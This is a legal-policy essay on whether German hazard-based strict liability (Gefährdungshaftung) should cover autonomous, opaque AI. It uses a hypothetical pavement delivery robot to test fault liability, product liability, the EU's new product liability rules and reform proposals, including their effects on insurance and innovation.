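# Does hazard-based strict liability fit opaque, autonomous AI?

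## How hazard-based strict liability works and where autonomous AI strains the law

Under hazard-based strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*), German law makes whoever operates certain dangerous things pay for the harm those things cause, even if the operator did nothing wrong. The rule covers cars, railways, aircraft and nuclear plants, but not artificial intelligence as such. German and European lawyers have argued for about a decade over whether it should, because AI systems that learn from data sometimes cause harm through a decision that nobody programmed or foresaw and nobody can explain afterwards. The question matters most when everyone was careful, because German law otherwise leaves a loss with the person who suffers it unless someone else was at fault or a product was defective.

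A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A courier company runs a small delivery robot on city pavements. It bought the robot from a developer, whose trained model steers it. While moving at walking pace, the robot swerves and knocks over a pedestrian, who breaks a hip and loses months of earnings. The robot's logs record the swerve but not its cause. The company had maintained the robot and followed the instructions, and the developer had tested the model as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably demand. The pedestrian wants compensation from the company or the developer.

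### Three grounds for a claim

German law has three kinds of liability that might apply, and the pedestrian would have to prove something different under each.

| | Who pays | What the victim must prove | How the defendant escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability (§ 823 of the Civil Code, BGB) | Whoever was careless | Injury, breach of a duty of care, causation | By having taken due care |
| Product liability | The producer | Injury, a defect in the product, causation | Chiefly by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
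| Hazard-based strict liability | The keeper of a listed source of danger | Injury, and that the listed danger brought it about | Chiefly by showing force majeure |

Fault liability is the general rule, so the parties argue about duties of care, such as how often the company should have checked the sensors or whether the developer should have tested the robot in the rain. Since a 1968 judgment on a contaminated poultry vaccine, courts have required a producer whose goods left the factory defective to show that it was not at fault. This helps victims, but not when the developer can show that it was not at fault. The pedestrian also cannot treat the robot as the company's employee, because the rule on employers (§ 831 BGB) covers only human helpers.

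Product liability requires a defect rather than fault, and hazard-based liability requires neither. According to Herbert Zech's *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien* (2013), fault liability attaches to conduct the law disapproves of, whereas hazard-based liability attaches to the creation of an abstract danger that the law permits. For example, a pedestrian may fend off a particular car but has no right to stop people driving. In effect, the law allows the keeper to create this danger in return for a duty to pay for the resulting harm.

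### The model case: § 7 of the Road Traffic Act

The strict liability rule most familiar to Germans is § 7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG). If the operation of a motor vehicle kills or injures someone or damages property, the keeper must compensate the victim. The keeper (*Halter*) is the person who uses the vehicle on their own account and has actual control over its use. This is usually the owner, but it can also be someone with a long lease.

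The harm must come from the vehicle's operating danger (*Betriebsgefahr*), which the courts interpret broadly. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice applied § 7 to a car that had caught fire through a technical fault while parked in an underground garage. The keeper's main defence is force majeure, which covers only external events so exceptional that nobody could have foreseen or prevented them, even with the utmost care. Brake failures and software faults do not qualify because they originate within the vehicle. Until 2002 a keeper could also escape liability by proving that the accident was unavoidable, but the legislature then removed that defence against claims by pedestrians and cyclists.

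A liability cap and compulsory insurance also make the rule workable. The Act limits what the keeper owes for personal injury in one accident to five million euros, or ten million if an automated driving function caused the accident. Every keeper must carry liability insurance, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Someone run over by a courier van therefore never needs to find out why it swerved.

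The pavement robot is arguably a motor vehicle too, since the Act counts any land vehicle that moves by machine power and does not run on rails. But § 8 has long exempted vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 kilometres an hour. Since 2021 the exemption has not covered vehicles with an autonomous driving function as the Act defines it, but that definition requires technical equipment designed for road traffic. If the courier's robot lacks this equipment, § 7 does not apply, and a pedestrian whose hip it breaks is far worse off than one who suffers the same injury when hit by the van. The exemption rests on the idea that slow machines are not very dangerous, which is reasonable for a tractor with a driver but less obviously so for a machine that picks its own path among pedestrians.

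### A closed list

The usual justification for hazard-based strict liability is that a person who creates a special danger, controls it and profits from it should pay for the harm it causes. Economists add that strict liability makes that person consider how much of the activity to do, as well as how carefully to do it.

Hazard-based strict liability came in with the railway. The Prussian Railway Act of 3 November 1838 made railway companies liable for harm to passengers, goods and bystanders unless they proved that the victim was at fault or that an unavoidable accident from outside caused the harm. The dangerous nature of the enterprise did not count as such an accident. Strict liability for motor vehicles followed in 1909 and for aircraft in 1922. Later statutes covered medicines, in response to the thalidomide disaster, and from 1990 genetic engineering and environmentally harmful installations.

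Under the enumeration principle, only the legislature can add to the list of things subject to hazard-based strict liability, and courts do not extend the list by analogy. In the leading case, a storm tore a Zeppelin from its moorings at Echterdingen, near Stuttgart, in 1908, and a spectator was among the injured. The Imperial Court refused in 1912 to apply the existing strict-liability statutes to airships, so the spectator could rely only on fault liability. The legislature added aircraft to the list in 1922. In 1971 the Federal Court of Justice likewise refused to extend strict liability to a burst water main, and in 1977 the legislature extended the relevant statute to pipelines.

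So strict liability tends not to cover a new technology in the years when people know least about it. According to Zech, the German rules on dangerous technology cover development risks, meaning dangers that nobody could have known of at the time, but only where the danger comes from a source already on the list. A court that wanted to treat the delivery robot like a van would be going against a century of precedent.

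### Autonomy and opacity

Two properties of AI bear on the pedestrian's claim, and writers on the subject often run them together.

Gerhard Wagner, a professor of private law at the Humboldt University of Berlin, calls a system autonomous if it chooses between options and its software did not fix the choice in advance. This definition does not require a mind or free will. The delivery robot meets it because its developer trained a model on examples instead of writing a rule for every situation on a pavement, and the robot then encountered a situation that was in none of the examples. Autonomy risk is the risk that such a system makes a harmful decision that its programming did not fix and nobody could foresee.

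A system is opaque if nobody can explain after an accident why it behaved as it did. Zech, in *Risiken digitaler Systeme* (2020), also treats predictability beforehand and explainability afterwards as separate problems of learning systems. In a conventional program, he explains, each symbol has a definite meaning or function, so an expert can follow the steps. An artificial neural network is opaque because its internal processing has no such layer of symbols, and what it has learned is stored in the structure of the network as a whole.

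Opacity and autonomy can occur separately. If the logs had shown that the robot swerved because it mistook a drifting plastic bag for a child, its decision would be explicable, even though nobody had fixed it in advance or foreseen it. An old payroll program may follow fixed rules but be so tangled that nobody can work out how an error occurred.

Opacity and autonomy weaken different parts of a victim's claim. Opacity makes the claim hard to prove, because the victim cannot find the defect or careless act that may well have caused the harm. Autonomy can mean there was no careless act, since nobody breaches a duty by failing to prevent what no reasonable person could have foreseen. Courts can ease the problem of proof by ordering defendants to open their files or by shifting the burden of proof. Better evidence does not solve the problem autonomy creates, and may only confirm that everyone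 was careful.

This weakens the case that the German states' justice ministries have made against any new strict liability for AI. Their working group, the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, argued in *Haftungsfragen der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023) that the typical risks of AI mainly make the course of events harder to trace and prove, rather than increase the potential for harm, so changes to the law of evidence would be enough. That argument is persuasive for opacity but less so for autonomy, which the group also names among the typical risks. A pedestrian who has every document and finds no breach of duty in any of them gains nothing from easier proof of fault, and is left with the claim for a defective product.

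### The law in December 2026

That claim has just become stronger. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 23 October 2024 replaces a 1985 directive, and Germany has transposed it through a new Product Liability Act. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the Act that month, with the new rules applying from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). They cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The Directive originally gave the date as 9 December, but *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), published in the EU's Official Journal, corrected it. Older robots stay under the German Act of 1989, so the robot in this example is one that the developer sold in 2027.

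The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the government bill of February, treats software as a product in its own right, whether it sits on a device or runs in the cloud. Only free and open-source software from outside any business activity is exempt. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. A producer who can still supply updates is legally considered to control the product and can be liable for software defects that arise later. A parliamentary committee reported on the bill before the vote, so the final wording may differ in places, though the Directive leaves national legislatures little room on the main points.

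The rules on evidence address opacity directly. Once the pedestrian has made the claim plausible, the court orders the developer to disclose the relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the developer refuses, or if the pedestrian shows that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the pedestrian need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely.

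A robot that veers into a pedestrian for no apparent reason seems to have malfunctioned, and the pedestrian may well win on that ground. But the developer has two replies, the first of which is that the robot was not defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect, and people are not entitled to expect that nothing ever goes wrong. If the robot makes such a mistake on only a tiny fraction of trips, and no available design does better, a court could find that it was as safe as it had to be. The presumptions help the pedestrian prove a defect, but they do not make every harmful decision a defect.

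The other reply is the development-risk defence, which the bill keeps. Under it, the developer is not liable if the objective state of science and technology did not allow anyone to discover the defect at the relevant time. Zech argues that product liability has this exception, unlike the German strict-liability rules for technology, because it makes up for the producer knowing more than the consumer. The producer has no such advantage when nobody knows of the danger. How far the defence protects AI developers is uncertain. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice denied it to the producer of a mineral-water bottle that had exploded. No inspection could have found the flaw, but the danger of such flaws was well known. One could likewise argue that every developer knows that trained models sometimes misjudge a situation. A developer would answer that the weakness behind this swerve was new to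 science. No German court has yet had to choose between these arguments under the new Act.

If either reply succeeds, the developer owes nothing and the pedestrian recovers nothing from anyone. The courier company is not a producer unless it substantially altered the robot, so it is liable only if it was at fault, which it was not.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second measure, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier through duties to disclose evidence and rebuttable presumptions about causation. In February 2025 the Commission said it foresaw no agreement on the text, and it withdrew the proposal later that year. The pedestrian lost little from the withdrawal, because the proposal still required someone to have been at fault. Only the European Parliament had proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, in a 2020 draft,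 and the Commission did not adopt the idea.

For road accidents, the new Act is supported by the keeper's liability under the Road Traffic Act. The Bundesregierung gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes because its connected navigation service suddenly fails. The car's producer and the navigation provider may both be liable, but so is the keeper. The motor insurer can therefore pay the victim first and recover the money from the other two afterwards, leaving the companies to settle the difficult argument about defects among themselves.

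In September 2022 the German Jurists' Conference, a gathering of lawyers that votes on proposals for law reform, called for a rule modelled on § 7 for operators of autonomous digital systems, according to the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“. The rule would vary with the sector and with the degree of autonomy and risk. It would apply only where running the system endangers people and property considerably, as cars and aircraft do. A light robot that moves at walking pace might not meet that condition.

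## The case for strict liability and its effects on precaution, innovation and insurance

Herbert Zech's expert opinion for the Jurists' Conference made a proposal that would have covered the pavement robot. According to the summary by the justice ministries' AG „Digitaler Neustart“, Zech wanted strict liability for digital systems that learn or exchange data over a network and that directly control hardware, regardless of the machine's weight or speed. The producer would be liable, as would any operator whose main business is running such systems. His argument depends more on who can know how dangerous robots are than on the danger itself.

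### What courts do not know

Under fault liability, a judge decides after the accident what the developer or operator ought to have done. Zech's *Haftung für künstliche Intelligenz* describes the court as fixing the tolerable level of risk by weighing the usefulness of the conduct against its dangers, then deriving a duty of care from the result. This works well enough for familiar hazards such as icy steps. But when a technology is still under development, the court knows less about it than the people who build and run it. The court may also treat a danger as foreseeable because it has since materialised.

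Suppose an extra check on the robot's camera feed costs €1 per trip and cuts the expected harm to pedestrians from €6 to €3. A court that doesn't know the check is possible won't require it, so a company liable only for fault can leave it out, saving €1 and exposing pedestrians to €3 more in expected harm. A company that pays for every injury will install the check even if no judge or regulator has heard of it, because spending €1 saves €3. The disclosure rules in the new Product Liability Act narrow this gap, but a developer can only disclose what it has recorded, and it has little reason to investigate precautions that nobody demands.

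Instead of imposing strict liability, courts could raise duties of care until hardly anyone meets them. Zech objects that a breach of such a duty makes the conduct unlawful, so people exposed to the danger could obtain an injunction. By imposing a duty that nobody can fulfil, judges would in effect ban the activity, whereas strict liability leaves it lawful.

Fault liability gives potential victims a reason to protect themselves, because they bear the losses that occur even when everyone else is careful. Zech thinks this incentive matters little when people don't know about a risk or can't avoid it. Pedestrians, for example, can hardly avoid using pavements. He suggests that fault liability may have promoted technology at victims' expense in the early industrial period, but argues that doing so today would be unjust and could turn the public against the technology.

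### How many trips to run

If the courts know about the camera check and require it, the company will install it under either rule. Under fault liability, a careful company then bears €1 per trip, and pedestrians bear the remaining €3 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company bears all €4.

A trip worth €2 to the company, after its other costs, therefore goes ahead only under fault liability. The check and the remaining harm together cost €4, so society loses €2 each time. A trip worth €5 goes ahead under both rules, as it should. The rules differ only for trips worth between €1 and €4, which a careful company would run under fault liability even though they cost society more than they are worth. Duties of care rarely prevent such trips, because a court considers how carefully the company ran the robot, not whether the parcel was worth sending by robot.

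The example leaves out what the company would do instead. The AG „Digitaler Neustart“ expects autonomous systems to reduce the dangers from human error. Suppose a bicycle courier making the same delivery causes €5 of expected harm even when riding carefully. The courier and employer are liable only for fault, so they pay nothing towards that €5, whereas under strict liability the robot costs the company €4. If the two options were otherwise equal, strict liability for robots alone would encourage the company to use the courier, the more dangerous option. This distortion does not arise with vans, whose keepers are already strictly liable. The activity-level argument is therefore stronger where robots replace vans, or make trips nobody made before, than where they replace cyclists.

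Zech also expects strict liability to lead to safer designs, because a company that must pay for any remaining harm gains from making its robot safer even after it has met its duty of care, which it would not under fault liability. This incentive only works if the liable party can improve the technology, and a courier company cannot retrain the developer's model. Zech relies on contracts to pass the incentive on to the developer, for instance through a lower price for a robot with a bad accident record. A small courier may have little bargaining power against a large developer, but under Zech's proposal to the Jurists' Conference the developer would be directly liable anyway.

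### Three stages, and the votes of 2022

Zech would introduce these changes gradually. In the short term, courts would adapt duties of care and the burden of proof, with product liability playing a large part. In the medium term, the legislature would consider strict liability for certain clearly defined digital systems. In the long term, once people can no longer avoid such systems in daily life, the legislature would discuss a public accident insurance scheme.

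Legislation has since put much of the first stage in place. The Frühjahrskonferenz (2019), the spring meeting of the German states' justice ministers, saw no need for a general strict liability rule in the areas it had examined, as long as certain conditions were met. One was that product liability must cover at least standardised software, which the new Act ensures. Another was that the vehicle keeper's liability must extend to automated driving, and that a hacking attack must not count as force majeure.

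The Jurists' Conference moved on to the second stage in September 2022. Its civil law section resolved that producers of autonomous digital systems should be strictly liable even if the product had no defect, under separate rules for individual sectors. It adopted two tiers of liability for operators. Every operator of a digital system, autonomous or not, would be presumed at fault unless it proved otherwise. Operators of the more dangerous autonomous systems, including consumers, would also face the stricter liability modelled on § 7 of the Road Traffic Act. Zech had wanted to exempt operators without specialist knowledge, since they can do little to reduce the risk.

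The Conference published no reasons, and its resolutions do not bind the legislature. If the robot fell outside the upper tier, the courier company could rebut the presumption by showing that it had taken care, and the injured pedestrian would have to rely on the new producer liability. In 2023 the AG „Digitaler Neustart“ still held that no general strict liability rule was necessary.

### Risks that nobody knew of

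Some economists reject liability for development risks because nobody can take account of a danger they have never heard of. Zech quotes an example from Hans-Bernd Schäfer and Claus Ott, who wrote a standard German textbook on the economics of private law. People long thought asbestos was harmless, so the threat of liability would hardly have led the operator of a public building to research its dangers. In such a case, strict liability compensates the victims but does not prevent the harm.

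Zech answers that people can be more or less ignorant of a technology's risks. Anyone who uses a technology that few people have studied knows that it is little studied, and can wait, test for longer or start with a small number of machines. This argument applies better to learning systems than to asbestos, because the developer of a delivery robot knows that the model will sometimes misjudge a situation, even if the developer cannot list those situations in advance.

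Still, a general warning gives a company little basis for calculating expected harm. The company in the example could decide which trips to run because it knew that the expected harm was €3. If it wrongly guesses €1, it will run too many trips, and if it guesses €10, it will run too few. Zech concedes that the user of a new technology cannot reliably work out the best level of activity. His argument still holds as long as the company's guess is better than the court's, which is likely for a developer with millions of kilometres of test data but much less likely for a café owner who has leased one robot.

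### Does strict liability chill innovation?

Zech considers the most important objection to strict liability to be that it deters useful innovation. He replies that strict liability forbids nothing and lets companies judge whether a technology is worth its risks. A regulator that knew too little to make that judgment might have to ban the technology. He also compares strict liability with patent law, which gives inventors the benefits of a new technology for a time, although no general rule makes them bear its risks.

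But he acknowledges that patents keep out imitators, not competitors with a different solution. Developers also don't capture all the value of the knowledge their experiments produce. If the €2 robot trip taught other firms something worth €3, its total value would be €5 and its total cost €4. Strict liability would then stop the trip even though it would benefit society overall.

The best-known evidence comes from American product liability and predates the current AI industry. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers' expected liability costs with their research spending and new products. Innovation tended to rise with liability costs at low and moderate levels, but to fall at very high levels. At the sample average, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 per cent. The link was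 stronger for research on products than on production processes, as expected if firms were redesigning products to make them safer.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that liability risk reduced innovation in medical implants. Around 1990, mass litigation over jaw and breast implants sharply raised the liability risk of the companies that supplied the raw materials. Some large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers because those sales earned them little compared with the cost of defending lawsuits. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the risk rose. Implant patents fell by about 36 per cent relative to the others, while the suppliers' own patenting showed no significant change.

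The implant study bears more directly on AI, because many robots may depend on a model from a company that earns most of its money elsewhere. That company might refuse to supply robot makers if it faced open-ended liability for injuries the robots cause. But American litigation, with its juries and punitive damages, differs greatly from a German statute that caps damages. The two studies suggest that the size of the liability, and whether it falls on someone with a substantial stake in the product, matter more than the fact that a company is liable. Zech wants clear conditions and capped amounts, so that companies can calculate what they might owe.

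### Firms that cannot pay

Strict liability gives a company no financial incentive to avoid the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. Consider a robot firm with €1 million in assets and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing €50 million of harm. The expected harm is €5,000, but the firm can lose only its €1 million, so its expected loss is €100. A safety measure that cost €1,000 and halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by €2,500 but the firm's expected loss by only €50, so the firm would not buy it.

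Companies can exploit this by putting a risky activity into a subsidiary with little capital. Zech suggests either compulsory liability insurance, which he thinks best suits small, frequent harm, or proof of financial cover, which German law already requires for some environmental and genetic engineering risks. An insurer that covers the full €50 million must charge at least €5,000 to break even, so the firm pays for the whole risk through its premium. This improves safety only if the insurer can recognise a safer robot and charge less for it.

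Zech proposes caps on liability because insurers are reluctant to write unlimited cover. The Road Traffic Act has such caps, and the European Parliament's 2020 draft combined them with compulsory insurance. But a cap of €10 million would reduce the firm's expected liability from €5,000 to €1,000 and leave the victims to bear the rest. Zech's case for strict liability depends on making whoever controls the risk bear all of it, so the caps that make the risk insurable also remove some of the benefit of strict liability.

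### What insurers will cover

Motor insurers set premiums from long records of accidents. Pavement robots have no comparable record, and a software update can change how a whole fleet behaves overnight, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to next year's.

Correlated losses are a harder problem for insurers. Consider an insurer that covers 10,000 robots, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a €100,000 claim in a given year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or €1 million, and will hardly ever see more than twenty. But if all the robots run the same model, there might instead be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a fault that makes every one of them injure someone. The expected cost is still €1 million a year, but most years bring no claims and about one year in a thousand brings claims of €1 billion. The insurer needs far more capital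 to cover this second portfolio.

American insurers began to guard against such losses in 2025. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for the industry, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to exclude AI liabilities. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once.

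Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI losses. The reinsurer Munich Re has covered underperforming AI models since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began to offer a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI tools that fail to perform as expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched in July 2025, links its insurance to audits against a safety standard. Such audits could partly make up for the missing loss data, but they do not address correlated losses.

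A legislature that made insurance compulsory for robot operators could not rely on insurers to offer it voluntarily. German motor insurers must, with few exceptions, accept anyone who applies for the statutory minimum cover. Without a similar duty for robots, operators who could not find an insurer would have to stop operating, so insurers would in practice decide which robots could run.

Some potential harms are too large for any insurer to cover or any defendant to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes that when an AI system injures someone in a way that could have ended in catastrophe, courts add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took. Suppose a deployment has a one in a million chance of causing €100 billion in harm, an expected loss of €100,000. If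 one in ten such deployments leads to a smaller accident and a successful claim, punitive damages of €1 million per claim would make the developer's expected punitive damages equal to that expected loss.

Weil's remedy would require the court to estimate the probability of a disaster that had never happened, and Zech says courts lack that kind of knowledge. The remedy also fits German law badly, because German tort law compensates victims and does not punish defendants. In 1992 the Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian judgment. A German legislature that liked the idea would probably have to use something like a levy on developers.

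### Harm that nobody can trace

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault or a defect, but the victim must still show which system caused the harm. If a delivery robot swerves into a pedestrian because it received false position data, the pedestrian can identify the robot, but perhaps nobody can tell whether the data came from another company's robot, a mapping service or the city's traffic platform.

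Zech argues that if the operator of the visible machine always pays, whoever supplied the bad data has no reason to be more careful. Zech also sees a problem if nobody can identify a responsible party, because victims then bear the loss and everyone in the network has little reason to be careful. Ebers, Gsell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neue europäische Produkthaftung* that the new product liability rules cover digital services connected with a product, and can make the producer of the finished product liable for dangers that other companies add. That gives the pedestrian someone to sue, but it does not identify who sent the false data.

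As a long-term solution, Zech proposes an accident insurance scheme modelled on Germany's statutory insurance for accidents at work. Victims would only have to show that a listed type of digital system was an essential cause of their injury, without identifying the particular system or its operator. Producers and professional operators would pay the contributions. Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner propose an industry fund for a similar problem.

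Such a scheme could weaken the incentive to take care, since the fund pays regardless of who was responsible. Zech would therefore set contributions by risk class, add surcharges for misconduct and let the insurer recover money from anyone who had breached a duty. The insurer would still have to prove the breach, but it could face a developer on more equal terms than an injured pedestrian could. It would also handle every claim, so it could collect the loss data that private insurers now lack.

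Gerhard Wagner thinks collective schemes of this kind are not yet needed. Zech, who puts his own scheme last, nearly agrees. He accepts that when a physical machine injures someone, one can always identify the machine and, through it, the producer and the operator.

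## Whether AI is a distinct hazard and who counts as its keeper

Even when a pedestrian injured by an AI-steered robot can identify both its developer and the company running it, courts or lawmakers must still decide which of them should pay, and whether AI steering justifies making either pay without fault. On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a regulation on the subject and attached a complete draft, which made operators liable.

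### The Parliament's draft

The text developed from a report that Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, had submitted to the European Parliament (2020) that spring. Operators of high-risk systems, which an annex would list, would be strictly liable for any harm the systems caused unless they could show force majeure. Operators of other AI systems would be liable only for fault, but would have to prove they had taken care, for example by choosing a suitable system, monitoring it and installing updates. Neither group could escape liability by showing that the system had acted autonomously.

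The Parliament distinguished two kinds of operator. A frontend operator has some control over the risk of running the system and benefits from its use. A backend operator continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support. The courier company is the frontend operator of its pavement robot, and a developer that keeps updating the steering model is a backend operator.

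Strict liability was capped at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain economic losses, and the victims of one accident had to share the sum. Insurance was compulsory for listed systems. The spring version had set the caps at €10 million and €2 million, according to a factsheet by Voss, in *Rechtslücke*. Under the lower cap, someone who needed lifelong care costing €4 million could have recovered only half through strict liability. German victims of self-driving cars might have lost out, because the Road Traffic Act's caps are higher and the regulation was to override conflicting national strict-liability rules.

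### The 2019 expert group's reasons

The idea of the operator came from *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, a group of independent experts appointed by the Commission. The group reasoned that whoever controls the risk of running a technology and benefits from it should pay for the harm, much as a keeper does. "Operator" is wider than "keeper" because a company can control a digital system it doesn't possess, for instance by changing its software remotely.

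The group considered strict liability appropriate for technologies that operate in non-private environments and may typically cause significant harm. It had in mind machines of a certain weight and speed, and named delivery and cleaning robots as candidates. Smart home appliances would usually not qualify, nor would an industrial robot in a closed hall. The group also worried that victims of new technology might receive less compensation than victims of an equivalent accident involving a person or a conventional machine. For example, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot might receive less than one hit by a van.

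If a system had both a frontend and a backend operator, the group would make the one with more control strictly liable. The Parliament instead made all operators jointly liable. A victim could claim the whole sum from any of them, and they would then divide it according to their degree of control. But the Parliament excluded backend operators already covered by product liability. A developer who was also the robot's producer would therefore have paid only for a defect, while the courier company, which had far less influence over the steering, would have paid even without one. Zech writes in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability* that the draft did not conclusively settle the responsibility of manufacturers.

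### Whether AI adds to the danger

Gerhard Wagner's 2021 critique of the draft measures risk by multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. A lawnmower endangers toes because it has a spinning blade, whether or not AI steers it. AI adds to the risk only if it makes accidents more frequent or more serious.

Suppose a mower pushed by a person injures a foot once in 10,000 hours, at an average cost of €20,000. The expected harm is €2 per hour. If a self-steering mower injures a foot once in 40,000 hours, at the same average cost, its expected harm is €0.50 per hour. A law that imposed strict liability only on AI systems would then apply to the safer mower but not the more dangerous one.

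The Parliament's definition of high risk included the degree of autonomy as a factor, alongside severity and probability. Voss's factsheet gives five reasons why victims might go without compensation: hacking, connections with other systems, autonomy, opacity and dependence on outside data. Most of these make it harder to find the person responsible or prove a claim, and have little to do with how much harm AI does.

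The best data come from road traffic. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published analyses in which its cars were involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

This supports Wagner's view that AI steering is not an extra hazard in itself. It is a weaker argument against strict liability for cars, because a car at 50 kilometres an hour can still kill someone, and § 7 of the Road Traffic Act applies to keepers regardless of how well their cars are driven. Waymo's analyses also provide little evidence about pavement robots, which move among pedestrians and may replace bicycle couriers.

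German courts justify one strict liability rule by the unpredictability of animal behaviour. Under § 833 of the Civil Code, someone who keeps a dog as a pet must pay if it injures a person, however small or good-natured the dog. So Wagner's formula doesn't explain all of German strict liability, and one could argue that a learning system is unpredictable in a similar way. But the same section lets keepers of working animals escape liability by proving that they took care. A commercial delivery robot is more like a working animal than a pet, so the analogy would only lead to presumed fault, which a careful courier company could rebut.

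### What would be on the list

Anyone who thinks that some AI systems are especially dangerous still has to name them. Voss's draft of April 2020 listed drones, self-driving cars, traffic management systems, autonomous robots and machines for cleaning public places. Wagner also criticises these categories. German law already imposes strict liability for drones as aircraft and for cars as motor vehicles, while "autonomous robots" could mean anything from a forklift to a toy. The Parliament dropped the list and adopted an empty annex.

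The Commission was to fill the annex later. Under the procedure in Voss's factsheet, researchers, companies, consumer groups or member states could suggest a system. The Commission and a standing committee would assess it, and the Parliament and the Council would have two months to object. A listing would take effect six months after its adoption. This would have been much faster than the ten years between the Zeppelin judgment and strict liability for aircraft. But the Commission would have made the choice that the enumeration principle reserves for the legislature, with no examples in the annex to guide it.

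The AI Act, the EU's 2024 safety law for AI, already lists high-risk systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs, recommends making a single operator strictly liable for a high-risk system. The study uses the AI Act's definition of high risk, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*.

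That list would be a poor substitute for the missing annex. It includes systems that sort job applications, assess creditworthiness or mark exams, largely because they can violate people's rights. Someone may miss out on a job or a loan because of such a system, whereas German strict liability mostly covers death, injury and property damage. The Act also covers AI in certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, but leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety legislation. The pavement robot would probably qualify only if its steering model counted as a safety component and the law required an outside body to assess the robot before sale. If a legislature adopted only the entries for physical products, it would be selecting products by their physical danger, as German law already does.

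General-purpose models are another candidate. The Future of Life Institute (2022), a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, called for strict liability for general-purpose AI systems as well as high-risk ones. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have capabilities that could pose a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the scale of training, not how the model is used. The same model might draft letters for one customer and direct a forklift for another. The robot's steering model could be small, specialised and far below the threshold. The threshold is better suited to the rare disasters that concern Gabriel Weil than to ordinary injuries such as a broken hip.

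Bertolini's own case for strict liability depends less on danger than on the cost of lawsuits. He argues that when several companies and a human user all contribute to an accident, working out who caused what is slow and expensive. He would make one party pay, insure the risk and pass the cost on through prices. He considers the 2024 Product Liability Directive inadequate because liability still depends on the product's lack of safety and the development-risk defence remains. He notes that its 1985 predecessor led to few lawsuits and even fewer successful ones.

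Bertolini wanted to turn the proposed AI Liability Directive into a strict liability regime, with a fault-based rule for high-risk systems as his second choice. In September 2024, the Parliament's research service had recommended including strict liability, according to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability*. Bertolini warned that withdrawing the proposal, as the Commission later did, would lead member states to adopt conflicting rules. His argument about litigation costs is good, but it applies to any complicated product with many suppliers, so it does not explain why AI alone needs a special rule.

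### Control moves to the producer

The owner of a self-driving car chooses the destination, but the model controls when the car brakes, as a driver would in a conventional car. Wagner concludes that control has moved from the user to the producer, and that liability should move with it. In the pavement case, this argument is persuasive about the swerve, because the courier company could neither foresee it nor retrain the model.

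Waymo develops its driving system and runs the fleet, so it would bear the cost of accidents whether the law held the producer or the operator liable. The choice matters when one company develops a system and another uses it.

Wagner would make producers strictly liable, without requiring the victim to prove a defect, but only for harm that results from the "digital danger". If the pavement robot's model mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and drives on, the developer is liable, even if no available model would have done better. The developer could no longer argue that the robot was as safe as the law required, or that nobody could have discovered the defect. If a wheel falls off, ordinary product liability applies.

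Even if AI does not make a machine more dangerous, Wagner can consistently hold the producer of a self-steering mower to stricter liability than the producer of an ordinary one, provided the reason for strict liability is control. Suppose ordinary mowers cause 100 injuries a year, nearly all through their users' mistakes, and the same number of self-steering mowers causes 25, nearly all through the model's decisions. The self-steering mowers are less dangerous, but only their producer can do much to prevent the remaining injuries.

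On this reading, though, Wagner's rule is hardly hazard-based in the traditional sense. It is closer to product liability without a defect requirement. It also has a drawback similar to the one in the Parliament's draft. The producer of self-steering mowers would pay for nearly all of the 25 injuries, while the producer of ordinary mowers would pay for few of the 100, because a user's mistake is not a defect. Strict liability would therefore raise the price of the safer product but not that of the more dangerous one. Wagner could answer that a product's price should reflect the harm it causes, but then the price of ordinary mowers should too.

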